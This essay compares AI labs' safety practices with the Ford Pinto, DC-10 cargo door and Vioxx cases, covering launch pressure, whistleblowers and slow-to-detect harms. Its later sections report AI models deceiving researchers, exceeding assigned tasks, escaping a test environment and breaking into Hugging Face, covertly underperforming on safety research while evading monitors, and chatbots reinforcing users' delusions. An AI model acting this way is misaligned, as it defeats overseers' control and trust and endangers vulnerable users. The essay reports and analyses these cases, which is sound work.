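That July, *The Washington Post* reported, citing anonymous employees, that OpenAI had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into about a week. One employee complained that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, though it admitted that the launch had been stressful for its staff. OpenAI's own safety report, published almost three months after the launch, describes more than 100 outside testers who had access to versions of the model from early March. If both accounts are right, some testing went on for two months before the launch,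 and the disputed week was only part of it.

The claim that OpenAI picked the date to beat Google appears in a lawsuit, *Raine v. OpenAI*. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. They allege that ChatGPT helped him plan his death and discouraged him from turning to his family. They also allege that OpenAI moved the launch forward after learning of Google's plans, cutting months of safety testing to a week.

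OpenAI answered in November 2025. It denied that ChatGPT had caused his death, argued that he had broken its terms of use, and said that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. A complaint and an answer are each one side's account, and the case has not produced a verdict that could settle the matter. 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう's *OpenAIがGPT-4oの迎合性への社内警告を無視して早期公開し自殺や妄想を招いたとして7件の訴訟を起こされた*, a page on an anonymous Japanese site that tracks corporate misconduct, still listed the suit as ongoing after mid-October 2026. (It is hardly an authority on Californian courts.)

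The same page describes seven more suits, filed in November 2025 on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o early despite internal warnings that it was too flattering and psychologically manipulative. OpenAI called the cases heartbreaking and said it was reviewing the complaints. Eight American states sued OpenAI in October 2026. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) point out in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states share lawyers and that their complaints have long passages in common, so the eight suits are not independent findings.

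Even if the Raines are right about the testing, a later launch might not have saved their son. The tests that OpenAI reportedly hurried were meant to check whether a model could help with things like weapons and cyberattacks, not how it would treat a suicidal teenager over several months. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations, and another month of short tests could easily have missed that.

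OpenAI also had eleven months between the launch and Adam Raine's death to repair GPT-4o, which ran on its own computers, whereas Ford would have had to recall every Pinto. (The flattering update to GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in late April 2025 came after he died.) If the safeguards were as weak as his parents allege, the launch date can explain their state in May 2024, but it explains much less about their state the following spring. The same problem arises with the Pinto's tank, which is a reason to examine what companies do after a launch at least as closely as the rush before it.

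### Shorter tests, and a model that failed them

Complaints about testing time continued after GPT-4o. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving some staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models. One person who had tested GPT-4, an earlier model, had been given six months, and said testers found some of its dangerous capabilities only after two months. OpenAI said automated tests had made the work faster. That is plausible, since a company can run thousands of automated tests overnight, but automation mostly helps with faults somebody has already thought to test for. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, wrote that month that it had relatively little time to test OpenAI's o3.

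In August 2026, however, OpenAI slowed development of a coming model, Astra, because of its possible ability to carry out cyberattacks. On 7 August, the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical" ability in this area, which means roughly that it could plan and carry out new attacks on well-defended targets by itself. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI's own safety rules then required it to slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place.

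News of a pause in training came eleven days later. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, linked it to the July incident in which an unreleased model escaped its test environment and AI agents broke into another company's systems. OpenAI confirmed the pause, but it was narrower than the headlines suggested. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for doing well. The pause covered the latest models that OpenAI intended to release. The company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer, while researchers did smaller runs and looked for more evidence that the models behaved as intended.

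OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored, and admitted to "great cost and delays to frontier research". Yet the interruption was short. GPT-6 Astra was out by 11 September, no more than five weeks after OpenAI had said it could not rule out Critical ability. The safeguards may have been ready, or OpenAI may not have wanted to hold back its model during a month when Anthropic, Google and Meta were all releasing theirs. The public record doesn't show which.

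The cancellation of OpenAI's next model is better evidence that safety concerns can stop a planned release. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but on 28 September it confirmed that it had cancelled the release because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that in internal tests the model had ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. The model was supposed to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help, so OpenAI gave up a product that customers would have wanted.

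### When a test result beats a date

A launch deadline seems to weaken safety before anyone sees a clear failure, because it limits how long people look for faults and makes it easier to approve a product despite an ambiguous test result. There is no good evidence that either Ford or OpenAI saw a clear failure, by a standard it had already accepted, and launched anyway to keep a date.

A standard agreed in advance makes results less ambiguous. Ford's engineers saw fuel tanks leak in tests at 21 miles an hour, but the only rear-impact standards were proposals that kept changing, so they could tell themselves that the tests proved little. OpenAI had defined "Critical" before it tested Astra, so it did not have to argue about whether the result was serious while a launch was approaching. Unlike Ford, it treated an inconclusive result as a reason to slow down.

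How much a company loses by waiting matters just as much, and here AI companies are better placed than Ford was. To move the Pinto's tank, Ford would have had to redo part of a $200 million investment and might have missed the model year. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month and, according to Gangwar, two more models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, only the week before. A fast race can therefore reduce what a company loses by cancelling any one release. OpenAI was also short of computing power that September. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. A company that is turning customers away loses less by postponing a new product.

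The kind of fault probably also affected OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. A business that hands work to an AI agent will be furious if the agent lies to it or opens applications without permission, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to hold the model back as well as a safety reason. The case is therefore weak evidence of what OpenAI would do with a model that was pleasant to use but dangerous to a small number of vulnerable people. Tests are also less likely to catch that kind of danger.

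The comparison with Ford's sunk commitment to the Pinto's design is therefore weak, because an AI developer can retrain or withdraw a model, but the comparison holds well for the pressure to stop looking for faults. OpenAI's resolve would face a harder test if a model failed just after a competitor had taken the lead, when OpenAI had nothing else new to sell. OpenAI would make the final decision itself. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal safety group recommends which safeguards a model needs, the company's leaders can approve or reject that advice, and a committee of the board oversees them. At Ford, too, the crash-test results went up the chain of command, and Iacocca gave the Pinto its final approval.

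## Internal warnings that did not stop the work: the DC-10 cargo door and AI companies

At Ford, the crash-test results reached the executives who approved the Pinto. An engineer at a subcontractor on the McDonnell Douglas DC-10, an airliner that entered service in 1971, warned his boss in writing, but the warning never left their company. Twenty months later, the accident he had predicted killed 346 people near Paris. Staff at AI companies warn more often and more publicly than he did, but outsiders can seldom tell whether they are right.

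### A door that looked locked

McDonnell Douglas developed the DC-10 in a race with Lockheed, whose L-1011 TriStar also had three engines and suited the same airlines. According to The Air Current, an aviation trade publication, McDonnell Douglas was determined to fly first, and in 1970 it did, by ten weeks. Boeing was selling wide-body jets too. An account of the crash by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) describes a common belief that the market could not support three such planes.

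At altitude, the air pressure inside an airliner is much higher than outside. The DC-10's passenger doors worked like plugs, so this pressure held them shut. The rear cargo door opened outwards to save room in the hold, and only its latches stopped the pressure from pushing it open. An electric motor turned the latches into place. A baggage handler then pulled down an outside handle, which slid locking pins behind the latches and closed a small vent. If the latches had not turned far enough, the pins were meant to block the handle, and the open vent was meant to keep the plane from pressurizing.

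But the linkage was weak enough to bend, so a handler could force the handle down with the latches half closed. This also shut the vent and switched off the cockpit warning light, which made the door look locked to everyone.

The cabin floor made this fault deadly. It had too little venting above the rear hold, so it would collapse if the door blew off, and this could damage the tail control cables that ran through its beams. In July 1970 the door blew off during a pressure test on the ground, and the floor collapsed. The DC-10 first flew the next month.

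On 12 June 1972, a cargo handler in Detroit had to use his knee to push down the handle of a DC-10's cargo door. He noticed that the door's vent hadn't quite closed and told a mechanic, who cleared the plane to leave. The door blew off at 11,750 feet over Windsor, Ontario, and part of the cabin floor collapsed. Smithsonian magazine's *A Tale of Two DC-10s* reports that the captain, Bryce McCormick, had worried about losing his controls and had practised for that in a simulator. He steered with the engines and got all 67 people back to Detroit alive. McDonnell Douglas called the failure an isolated incident.

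The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but can't order repairs, recommended that the handle not close unless the pins were fully in place and that the floor be protected from a sudden loss of pressure. The FAA could order repairs, and its staff drafted an airworthiness directive, which can ground a plane until its owner complies, but the agency never released it. According to Design News' *Designed for Disaster* (2009), the head of the FAA spoke to the president of McDonnell Douglas's airliner division, and they agreed that the company could handle the problem with service bulletins, which recommend repairs but don't require them. The FAA now calls this arrangement unprecedented for such an urgent safety problem.

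The bulletins called for better wiring for the motor, a support plate to stop handlers from forcing the handle, and a one-inch window through which they could check a locking pin on a door 15 feet above the ground. None of these changes protected the floor, because the FAA had accepted that extra vents would be difficult to install.

### Where the warning stopped

Dan Applegate was director of product engineering at Convair, the division of General Dynamics that built the DC-10's fuselage for McDonnell Douglas. On 27 June, 15 days after the Windsor accident, he wrote to his boss, J. B. Hurt, that the safety of the door's latches had been "progressively degraded" since 1968. He dismissed the service bulletins as Band-Aids. He wrote that cargo doors would come open at some time in the plane's twenty-odd years of service, and that he expected this to usually destroy the plane. He also warned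 that a bomb or a collision could collapse the floor even if the door were perfect. He wanted Convair to raise this with McDonnell Douglas at once.

Hurt did not dispute the facts. In his reply, which became public after the Paris crash, he warned that if Convair raised the matter, it might have to pay for much of the redesign. He called this "an interesting legal and moral problem". Convair's senior managers decided that McDonnell Douglas must already know about the danger and that it was not their job to tell the company.

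Both men were thinking about Convair's money. In his memo, Applegate also brought up the company's liability if a plane crashed. But Convair could have to pay for a redesign within months, while a crash might never happen.

McDonnell Douglas stood to lose sales. It never officially explained why it had opposed a directive, but Time's *The Great DC-10 Mystery*, published weeks after the Paris crash, suggested that it wanted to avoid bad publicity for a new plane. The FAA also links the affair to competition for the wide-body market. Competition is a plausible reason for the company's opposition, but the evidence is circumstantial. Neither account cites a decision that McDonnell Douglas changed because of Lockheed, and the company was doing well financially, with profits up 16% in 1973.

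It is less clear what John Shaffer, the head of the FAA, stood to lose by issuing the directive. He later argued that a service bulletin was just as effective, but according to Time, congressional records showed that several planes still lacked the changes eight months after the bulletin. In 1979, Time's *Debacle of the DC-10* called the agency's conduct "timid".

Applegate's memo probably would not have saved anyone even if Convair had passed it on, because everyone with the power to order a repair already had the main facts. McDonnell Douglas had seen the floor collapse in its own test and again over Windsor, and the NTSB had told the FAA about both the door and the floor.

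When the bulletins went out, McDonnell Douglas still had the plane that later crashed. Time reported that three inspectors had signed records saying it had the modification, though nobody had finished the work. On 3 March 1974, a handler at Orly airport in Paris closed the cargo door without unusual effort. He couldn't read the instructions beside the window, and nobody looked through it to check the pins. The door blew off at about 11,000 feet. The floor collapsed completely because rows of passengers sat above its weak part, a heavier load than the galley in the same place on the Windsor plane. The plane hit a forest 77 seconds after the door came off.

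The FAA issued its directive three days later. Design News argues that a binding order would likely have prevented the crash. That is convincing for an order to vent the floor but less so for one about the support plate, because inspectors who signed for the missing plate under a bulletin might have done the same under a directive. But the FAA supervises compliance with directives, so someone outside the factory would at least have had a chance to notice.

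### What it cost to criticise OpenAI

In 1980, after another DC-10 crash, an expert panel proposed that every airliner manufacturer consider setting up an internal safety organization to advise its managers. Boeing's board adopted the idea in 2019 after two 737 MAX crashes, according to The Air Current. The leading AI companies have had safety teams for years, and much of the industry's public dissent has come from people who worked on them.

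Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise it, and anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned, the news site Vox reported that month. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who quit that April, refused to sign, although he expected this to cost him about 85% of his family's wealth.

Sam Altman said he was embarrassed, had not known about the clause, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take back shares. OpenAI soon told former employees that it would not enforce the terms.

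In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to stop forbidding criticism about risks, to let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish people who went public after other channels had failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were too narrow, because those laws mostly protect people who report crimes and much of what worried the signatories was legal.

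OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record, agreed that debate was crucial, and already had an anonymous hotline. A hotline can protect the person who calls it, but it would not have changed what happened to Applegate's warning, because his managers did read it.

### What departing staff said

The best-known resignation is that of Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's team for controlling future AI much smarter than people. When he left in May 2024, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. In reply, Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do.

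Leike's complaint about computing power was unusually concrete. In 2023 OpenAI had promised his team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, and *Fortune* later reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team never received anything close to that. Only OpenAI knew how it had allocated its computing power, so outsiders could not check even this simple claim.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on the same team, is the closest parallel to Applegate. By his own account, he wrote an internal memo arguing that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its models. After a security incident, he sent the memo to members of the board, and the company gave him a formal warning for sending it. OpenAI fired him in April 2024. He says the company cited a leak, but that the memo was a large part of the reason. OpenAI says his security concerns did not lead to his dismissal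 and disputes his description of its security. Outsiders can't determine which account is right without the memo and his personnel file.

Others left with broader judgments. Miles Brundage, who had advised OpenAI on preparing for highly capable AI, wrote in October 2024 that neither the world nor any leading AI company was ready for it. OpenAI said it supported his decision to do research elsewhere. Steven Adler, another former OpenAI safety researcher, addressed competition most directly, arguing in January 2025 that even a company that wants to be careful has to reckon with rivals that cut corners to catch up. In his February 2026 resignation letter, Mrinank Sharma, who had led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, warned that the world was "in peril" and described how hard it was to let values govern actions. CNN reported that Anthropic thanked him for his work but pointed out that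 he had not been its head of safety.

These statements are much vaguer than Applegate's memo, in which he named the part that would fail and described what would happen next. Confidentiality agreements explain some of the vagueness. Another reason is that many of these people fear what a future model might do, and nobody can yet point to a specific defect. A company can answer a complaint about its culture with a statement of good intentions, leaving the public to decide whom to trust.

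### Signs at OpenAI in May and June 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. This case is better documented because OpenAI later published a technical report on when its staff noticed something wrong and what they decided.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet when they should not |
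| 27 June | A monitoring alert leads responders to a cybersecurity test; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | A second alert leads responders to find that agents have taken control of an internal service; OpenAI takes it offline |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume after repairs |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 17 July | OpenAI, still unaware of its role, contacts Hugging Face as a worried customer |
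| 19 July | A further alert starts the investigation that uncovers the link |
| 20 July | OpenAI tells Hugging Face and stops the tests |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the incident publicly |

OpenAI writes in its report that in early July, the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents did not know about the message board or understand what it meant, although an internal team had seen an agent using it almost six weeks earlier. The company concedes that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response".

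The decision to resume testing on 7 July looks a little like the DC-10 bulletins, because in both cases the repair addressed the last failure and left the wider hazard in place. McDonnell Douglas strengthened the latch but did not change the floor. OpenAI blocked the routes that its responders had found and restarted tests with agents that had already shown they would look for a way out. The agents found another route the next day.

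The resemblance is only partial, because Shaffer and McDonnell Douglas knew of an accident and two formal recommendations, while OpenAI's on-call staff had an odd alert from a test that was supposed to involve hacking. No public evidence shows that a rival's plans influenced the decision to continue, either. A busy company with no competitors could have made the same mistake, so the incident is better evidence of how information travels inside an AI company than of the effects of competition.

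OpenAI could also correct its mistake faster. It found the problem 12 days after resuming the tests, and by 25 July it had stopped all work with the main model involved. Airlines flew DC-10s with the vulnerable floor for nearly 21 months after Windsor.

### What the law protects

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, is the most specific American law for AI whistleblowers. It forbids developers of frontier models from punishing certain employees for warning the state's attorney general, federal authorities or their own superiors about a breach of the Act or a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. The Act defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and give monthly updates to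 the person who used it.

An engineer with Applegate's evidence would easily meet that standard. An employee who thought a chatbot was endangering a few suicidal teenagers probably would not, and someone who had noticed the odd behaviour at OpenAI in May might not either. The Act protects only employees whose work includes assessing or managing catastrophic risks, which leaves out contractors and any engineer on another team who happens to discover a problem. It doesn't protect anyone for going to a newspaper. California's general whistleblower law covers employees more widely, but only if they report what they reasonably believe is a breach of the law.

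Federal whistleblower protections mostly cover reports of particular offences. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies who report fraud against shareholders. Anthropic's staff therefore gained some protection when the company sold shares to the public, for instance if they report a belief that it is misleading investors about a dangerous model. Staff at OpenAI, which is still private, can report securities violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission. In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the Commission that OpenAI's contracts illegally discouraged such reports. OpenAI said its policy protected employees' right to report violations.

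The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would fill much of the gap. It would cover contractors as well as employees and protect reports of serious dangers to the public even if the company had broken no law. The European Union's whistleblower rules have covered breaches of its AI Act since August 2026.

### Easier to speak, harder to check

AI researchers can speak up with less risk to their careers than Applegate could. The aerospace industry was in a slump in the early 1970s, so an engineer who angered his employer had few other places to work, and Applegate avoided public comment even after the crash proved him right. Leike joined Anthropic within two weeks of leaving OpenAI. Competition helps safety here because a company that ignores its safety researchers may lose them to a rival.

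Easy exits have drawbacks, however. A researcher who resigns can no longer see what the company is doing, and the colleagues who stay may be those who worry less. Someone who joins a competitor also has a reason to criticise the old employer, or at least the old employer can say so. Many who leave keep shares in the company, which gives them a reason to say little.

A warning is much easier to judge from internal documents than from a resignation letter. Lawsuits made Applegate's memo public, and an employee copied Meta's internal research and showed the public what the company knew about its products. In the DC-10 case, investigators also recovered the cargo door after each accident and could measure how far the latches had turned. The equivalent evidence at an AI company is its logs, test results and internal messages, which the company controls.

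OpenAI gave outside researchers part of that evidence after the Hugging Face incident. But it asked them to study only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). The public has only OpenAI's account of what its staff saw in May and why they let the test continue in June.

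## Harm that is slow to show: Vioxx and chatbots

Merck sold the painkiller Vioxx for more than five years before withdrawing it in September 2004. The drug caused heart attacks, often in people already at risk because of their age, so its harm was harder to identify than the failure of a DC-10's cargo door, which investigators could recover and examine. If chatbots make some people ill, that will also be hard to establish, because people became psychotic or suicidal long before chatbots existed.

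### The race with Celebrex

Vioxx (rofecoxib) blocks COX-2, an enzyme that helps generate pain signals. Older painkillers such as naproxen can cause stomach bleeding, and drug companies hoped a COX-2 blocker would relieve pain without this side effect. Merck made Vioxx, and its main rival was Pfizer, which sold Celebrex.

NZ Herald's *Merck accused of rushing Vioxx*, a report from a trial in New Jersey, says Merck expected Vioxx to sell $889 million a year if it reached the market before Celebrex and $278 million if it came second. Vioxx came out four months after Celebrex. According to Pink Sheet's *COX-2 inhibitors top 20 mil. scripts*, Celebrex ended 1999 with 16.6 million prescriptions and Vioxx with 4.6 million. Yet Vioxx went on to sell about $2.5 billion a year, nearly three times what Merck had expected from coming first, so the company had badly overestimated how much it would lose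 by coming second.

It is less clear that the hurry caused the heart attacks. Karha and Topol (2004), two cardiologists who had long criticised Merck, point out in *The sad story of Vioxx, and what we should learn from it* that the trials behind the drug's approval lasted only three to six months and enrolled people at low risk of heart disease. But Merck was looking for stomach damage, the known side effect of such painkillers, and might have done the same without the hurry. Merck did have one early warning, described in Prospect's *How Merck made a killing* (2008), which draws on documents from the later lawsuits. In a 1997 study, Garret FitzGerald of the University of Pennsylvania found that Vioxx interfered with a hormone that thins the blood. He suggested that Merck and a competitor examine the risk, and both turned him down.

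### Twenty heart attacks against four

Merck began a trial called VIGOR in 1999 to show that Vioxx was easier on the stomach. For a median of nine months, 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis took either naproxen or twice the maximum dose of Vioxx then approved. Vioxx halved the rate of serious stomach problems, but 20 people taking it had heart attacks, compared with 4 on naproxen. Edward Scolnick, Merck's head of research, wrote to colleagues in March 2000 that the cardiovascular events were "clearly there".

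Readers of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which published the trial that November, could easily have missed the heart attack risk. *How Vioxx Exposed Conflicts of Interest at the Food and Drug Administration* (Berman, 2021) explains that the article reversed its comparison of the two drugs. For stomach problems, it gave the risk with Vioxx relative to naproxen, which was 0.5. For heart attacks, it gave the risk with naproxen relative to Vioxx, which was 0.2. This made a fivefold higher risk with Vioxx look like a benefit of naproxen, and the article suggested that naproxen protects the heart.

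The article also left out three of the 20 heart attacks. *Expression of Concern* (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005), a statement by the journal's editors, revealed that at least two of the article's authors had known about all three more than four months before publication. The researchers said they had stopped counting heart attacks a month before they stopped collecting other data. The omission weakened the warning less than the naproxen theory did, because 17 heart attacks against 4 is still alarming.

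Naproxen would have had to prevent 80% of heart attacks to explain the whole gap. Jüni and colleagues pooled the available evidence in *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib* (2004) and estimated that naproxen prevented about 14%. They also found that in trials up to the end of 2000, people on Vioxx had 2.3 times as many heart attacks as people on naproxen, another painkiller or a placebo, with little sign that it mattered which of these Vioxx was compared with. This is decent but not overwhelming evidence against the theory, because VIGOR alone supplied more than 20 of the 52 heart attacks.

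The rivalry with Celebrex is easier to see in this period than before the launch. In 2001 Merck compared the two drugs in a trial of 450 patients. Vioxx relieved pain no better than Celebrex, and eight people taking it had minor cardiovascular problems, against two on Celebrex. These numbers are too small to prove much, but a Merck scientist wanted to keep the result "VERY TIGHT". According to Prospect, the company left the cardiovascular figures out of an update it sent to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a week later. Merck also trained sales staff to dodge doctors' questions about heart attacks. The drug's label did not warn about the VIGOR findings until April 2002.

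Merck never ran the trial its critics wanted, one designed to measure the risk to the heart. APPROVe, the trial that ended sales, tested a possible new use for Vioxx, preventing growths in the colon. It gave about 2,600 people either Vioxx or a placebo. In the Vioxx group 3.5% had a heart attack or stroke, against 1.9% in the placebo group. Because the comparison was with a placebo, naproxen could not explain the difference. Merck withdrew the drug within about a week of learning the results.

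Critics estimate that Vioxx caused heart attacks or strokes in up to 140,000 Americans, killing about a third of them. Researchers calculated this figure from the number of prescriptions, the normal rate of heart disease and the extra risk in the trials, rather than by counting cases. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026) mentions a possible 1.3 million extra cases worldwide, a figure reached by applying the APPROVe trial's 16 extra cases per 1,000 people to all 80 million people who took Vioxx. That is almost certainly too high, because the APPROVe volunteers were meant to take the drug daily for three years, while many patients took it for a few weeks when they were in pain.

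### How many people it takes to see a doubling

Suppose an illness normally strikes a share *r* of people each year, and a product doubles that share. A researcher who follows *N* users and *N* similar non-users for a year expects 2*rN* cases among the users and *rN* among the non-users, a gap of *rN*. Chance makes this gap vary by about √(3*rN*). To have an 80% chance of detecting the doubling at the usual significance level, the researcher needs a gap about 2.8 times that variation. Solving for *rN* gives 3 × 2.8², so the study needs about 24 cases among non-users and 47 among users.

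Each group needs about 2,400 people if 1 person in 100 gets the illness each year, and about 2.4 million if 1 in 100,000 does.

Vioxx's approval trials were too small and too short to reveal its heart attack risk. They followed about 5,000 patients for at most six months, which gives no more than 2,500 patient-years of observation. At the rate in VIGOR's naproxen group, that would produce fewer than four heart attacks. VIGOR was only a sixth of the size needed to reliably detect a doubling of the heart attack rate, but it revealed the danger because the difference was fivefold.

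Doctors have no comparison group, so they can spot a drug's harm much more easily when the injury is normally rare. Take two hypothetical drugs that each harm 1 user in 100. The first causes heart attacks, which 1 in 100 users would have had anyway, and the second causes an injury that normally affects 1 person in 100,000. A doctor with 100 patients on the first drug sees two heart attacks instead of one and suspects nothing. A doctor with 100 patients on the second sees a case that would occur by chance in only one such group in a thousand. *The Tell-Tale Heart*, a population study of Vioxx and heart attacks, likewise says that a doctor was very unlikely to connect a heart attack with the drug, and so to report it.

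Thalidomide resembled the second drug. The German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling it as a sedative in late 1957, and women also took it for morning sickness. It stopped embryos' limbs from forming, so babies were born without arms, with their hands attached at the shoulder. *Long-term follow-up of thalidomide embryopathy* cites estimates of more than 10,000 affected children.

Doctors could see without statistics that something was terribly wrong, but they took four years to find the cause, not much less than the five years Vioxx was on sale. *Helen B. Taussig (1898-1986)*, a biographical article about an American doctor who investigated the disaster, reports that people suspected genes, pollution and nuclear tests before the German geneticist Widukind Lenz made the connection in November 1961. The two cases differed more in how quickly withdrawal followed the evidence. Thalidomide's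 withdrawal began that same month, while Vioxx stayed on sale for four and a half years after Merck had the VIGOR results. Thalidomide's injuries were so distinctive that they left little room for an alternative explanation like the naproxen theory.

### What medical records could have shown

Moslemzadeh and colleagues searched the records of British family doctors for people who had taken Vioxx and later had a first heart attack, stroke or heart failure. They found 3,218, and matched them with Vioxx users of the same age and sex, at the same practice, who had stayed well. The people who fell ill were somewhat more likely to be taking the drug at the time. This comparison would have revealed the risk three years after the launch. The researchers then compared each patient's use of Vioxx in the three months before they fell ill with their use in earlier three-month periods. That comparison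 would have revealed the risk in two years.

Studies of other countries' records gave similar results. A Danish study cited by Moslemzadeh and colleagues could have found the link in 18 months with a method that also uses patients' own histories, or in three and a half years with a conventional one. *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* (Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues, 2018) found that the link appeared in European records four years earlier than in reports from doctors and patients.

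These dates are optimistic, because the researchers already knew which drug and which illness to examine. A regulator checking thousands of combinations would have had many false alarms. Comparing patients with their own past also exaggerates the risk while a drug is becoming more popular, as Vioxx was in its early years. The British estimate was indeed higher after two years (3.9 times the normal risk) than over the whole period (1.8 times).

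Even the fastest method would have been slower than the VIGOR trial, whose results Merck had ten months after launch. The records would have been useful mainly as an independent check, because the British comparisons did not involve naproxen and Merck did not control the data.

### ChatGPT users in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. About 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.15% seemed unusually attached to the chatbot, with some users in both groups. For every 100 million users, 0.07% is 70,000 people and 0.15% is 150,000.

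These figures show that ChatGPT regularly talks to many people in serious trouble, so how it answers them matters. They do not show whether ChatGPT caused the trouble, because OpenAI published no comparison group. If 0.035% of similar people would show signs of psychosis or mania in a week without ChatGPT, it may be doubling the rate, but if 0.14% would, it may be halving it.

The signs are also hard to measure. OpenAI warns that a detector for something this rare has to tolerate false alarms. Suppose 0.05% of users are psychotic or manic, and a detector catches 80% of them and wrongly flags only 3 in every 10,000 of the rest. It will flag 0.07% of users, and more than 40% of those flags will be wrong. We also can't tell from a weekly figure how many people are affected in a year. If the same 0.15% of users plan suicide every week, the yearly figure is also 0.15%, but if they are different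 people each week, it is nearly 8%.

OpenAI also reported that an update had reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65% to 80%. That figure measures what the model writes, so it doesn't show whether fewer users became ill.

Research on whether chatbots cause psychosis has a similar gap. *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study at a large medical centre in which 61% of the "AI psychosis" cases were patients having their first episode. Chatbots may have triggered illness in vulnerable people, but people who are already becoming ill may also stay up all night talking to a chatbot, and the 61% figure fits both explanations. *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (Dupré, 2026) describes an analysis of transcripts in which chatbots frequently reinforced delusional users' beliefs, some of them dangerous. Like FitzGerald's hormone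 study, this suggests how harm could happen. It doesn't show how often harm happens, because the analysis began with people who were already delusional. A more recent paper, described in Dupré's *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing* (2026), links extensive use to psychological harm and suicide, but distress can also lead to extensive use.

Comparing patients with their own past worked for Vioxx partly because an approaching heart attack seldom makes anyone take a painkiller. The same comparison could mislead for chatbots, because an approaching manic episode may well make someone talk to a chatbot more, and the extra use could then look like the cause of the episode.

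An AI company could get around this by giving a new model to a random group of users first. Because users wouldn't choose their group, any later difference between them and everyone else would come from the model. If 0.07% of users normally show signs of psychosis or mania in a week, the company would need about 34,000 users per group to detect a doubling within that week. Detecting a 10% rise would take about 2.4 million per group, which is still a small fraction of ChatGPT's users. Merck could never have run such a large trial in a week. However, signs in a conversation are not a diagnosis, and a warmer model may simply get people to say more. The method would also miss illnesses that take months to develop.

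### AI harms from the easiest to the hardest to detect

The first delay below is how long OpenAI took to trace the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face to its own agents. The others are rough estimates.

| Harm | Why people notice it or miss it | What would reveal it | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A break-in by AI agents | It is a single event with a victim and computer logs | An ordinary investigation | About a week |
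| A model that covertly does poor work | Each failure looks like an honest one | The same tasks under different descriptions | Weeks or months |
| Gradual psychological harm | The illness is common without chatbots | Random rollouts, or chat logs joined to medical records | Years |
| Slightly worse decisions by many users | Often nobody records the outcome | Long trials that include people who don't use AI | Possibly never |

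OpenAI described a case of covertly poor work in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026). On matched coding tasks, its GPT-6 Astra model completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI described the work as safety research, and about 16% when OpenAI described it as research on making models more capable. The model failed most items under either description, so no single failure would look suspicious, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour. Detecting a gap of that size takes roughly 500 items under each description. Once someone thinks of making the comparison, an AI company can easily run it by giving a model each task twice and changing only the description.

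Worse decisions are at the bottom of the table because they produce few effects that researchers can count. If a chatbot's advice leads people to save slightly too little for retirement, they may not find out for thirty years, and may then attribute the shortfall to the stock market. The group of non-users available for comparison is also shrinking. Most arthritis patients never took Vioxx, but as AI spreads, the people who avoid it will become fewer and less typical of the population.

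### Who can study the conversations

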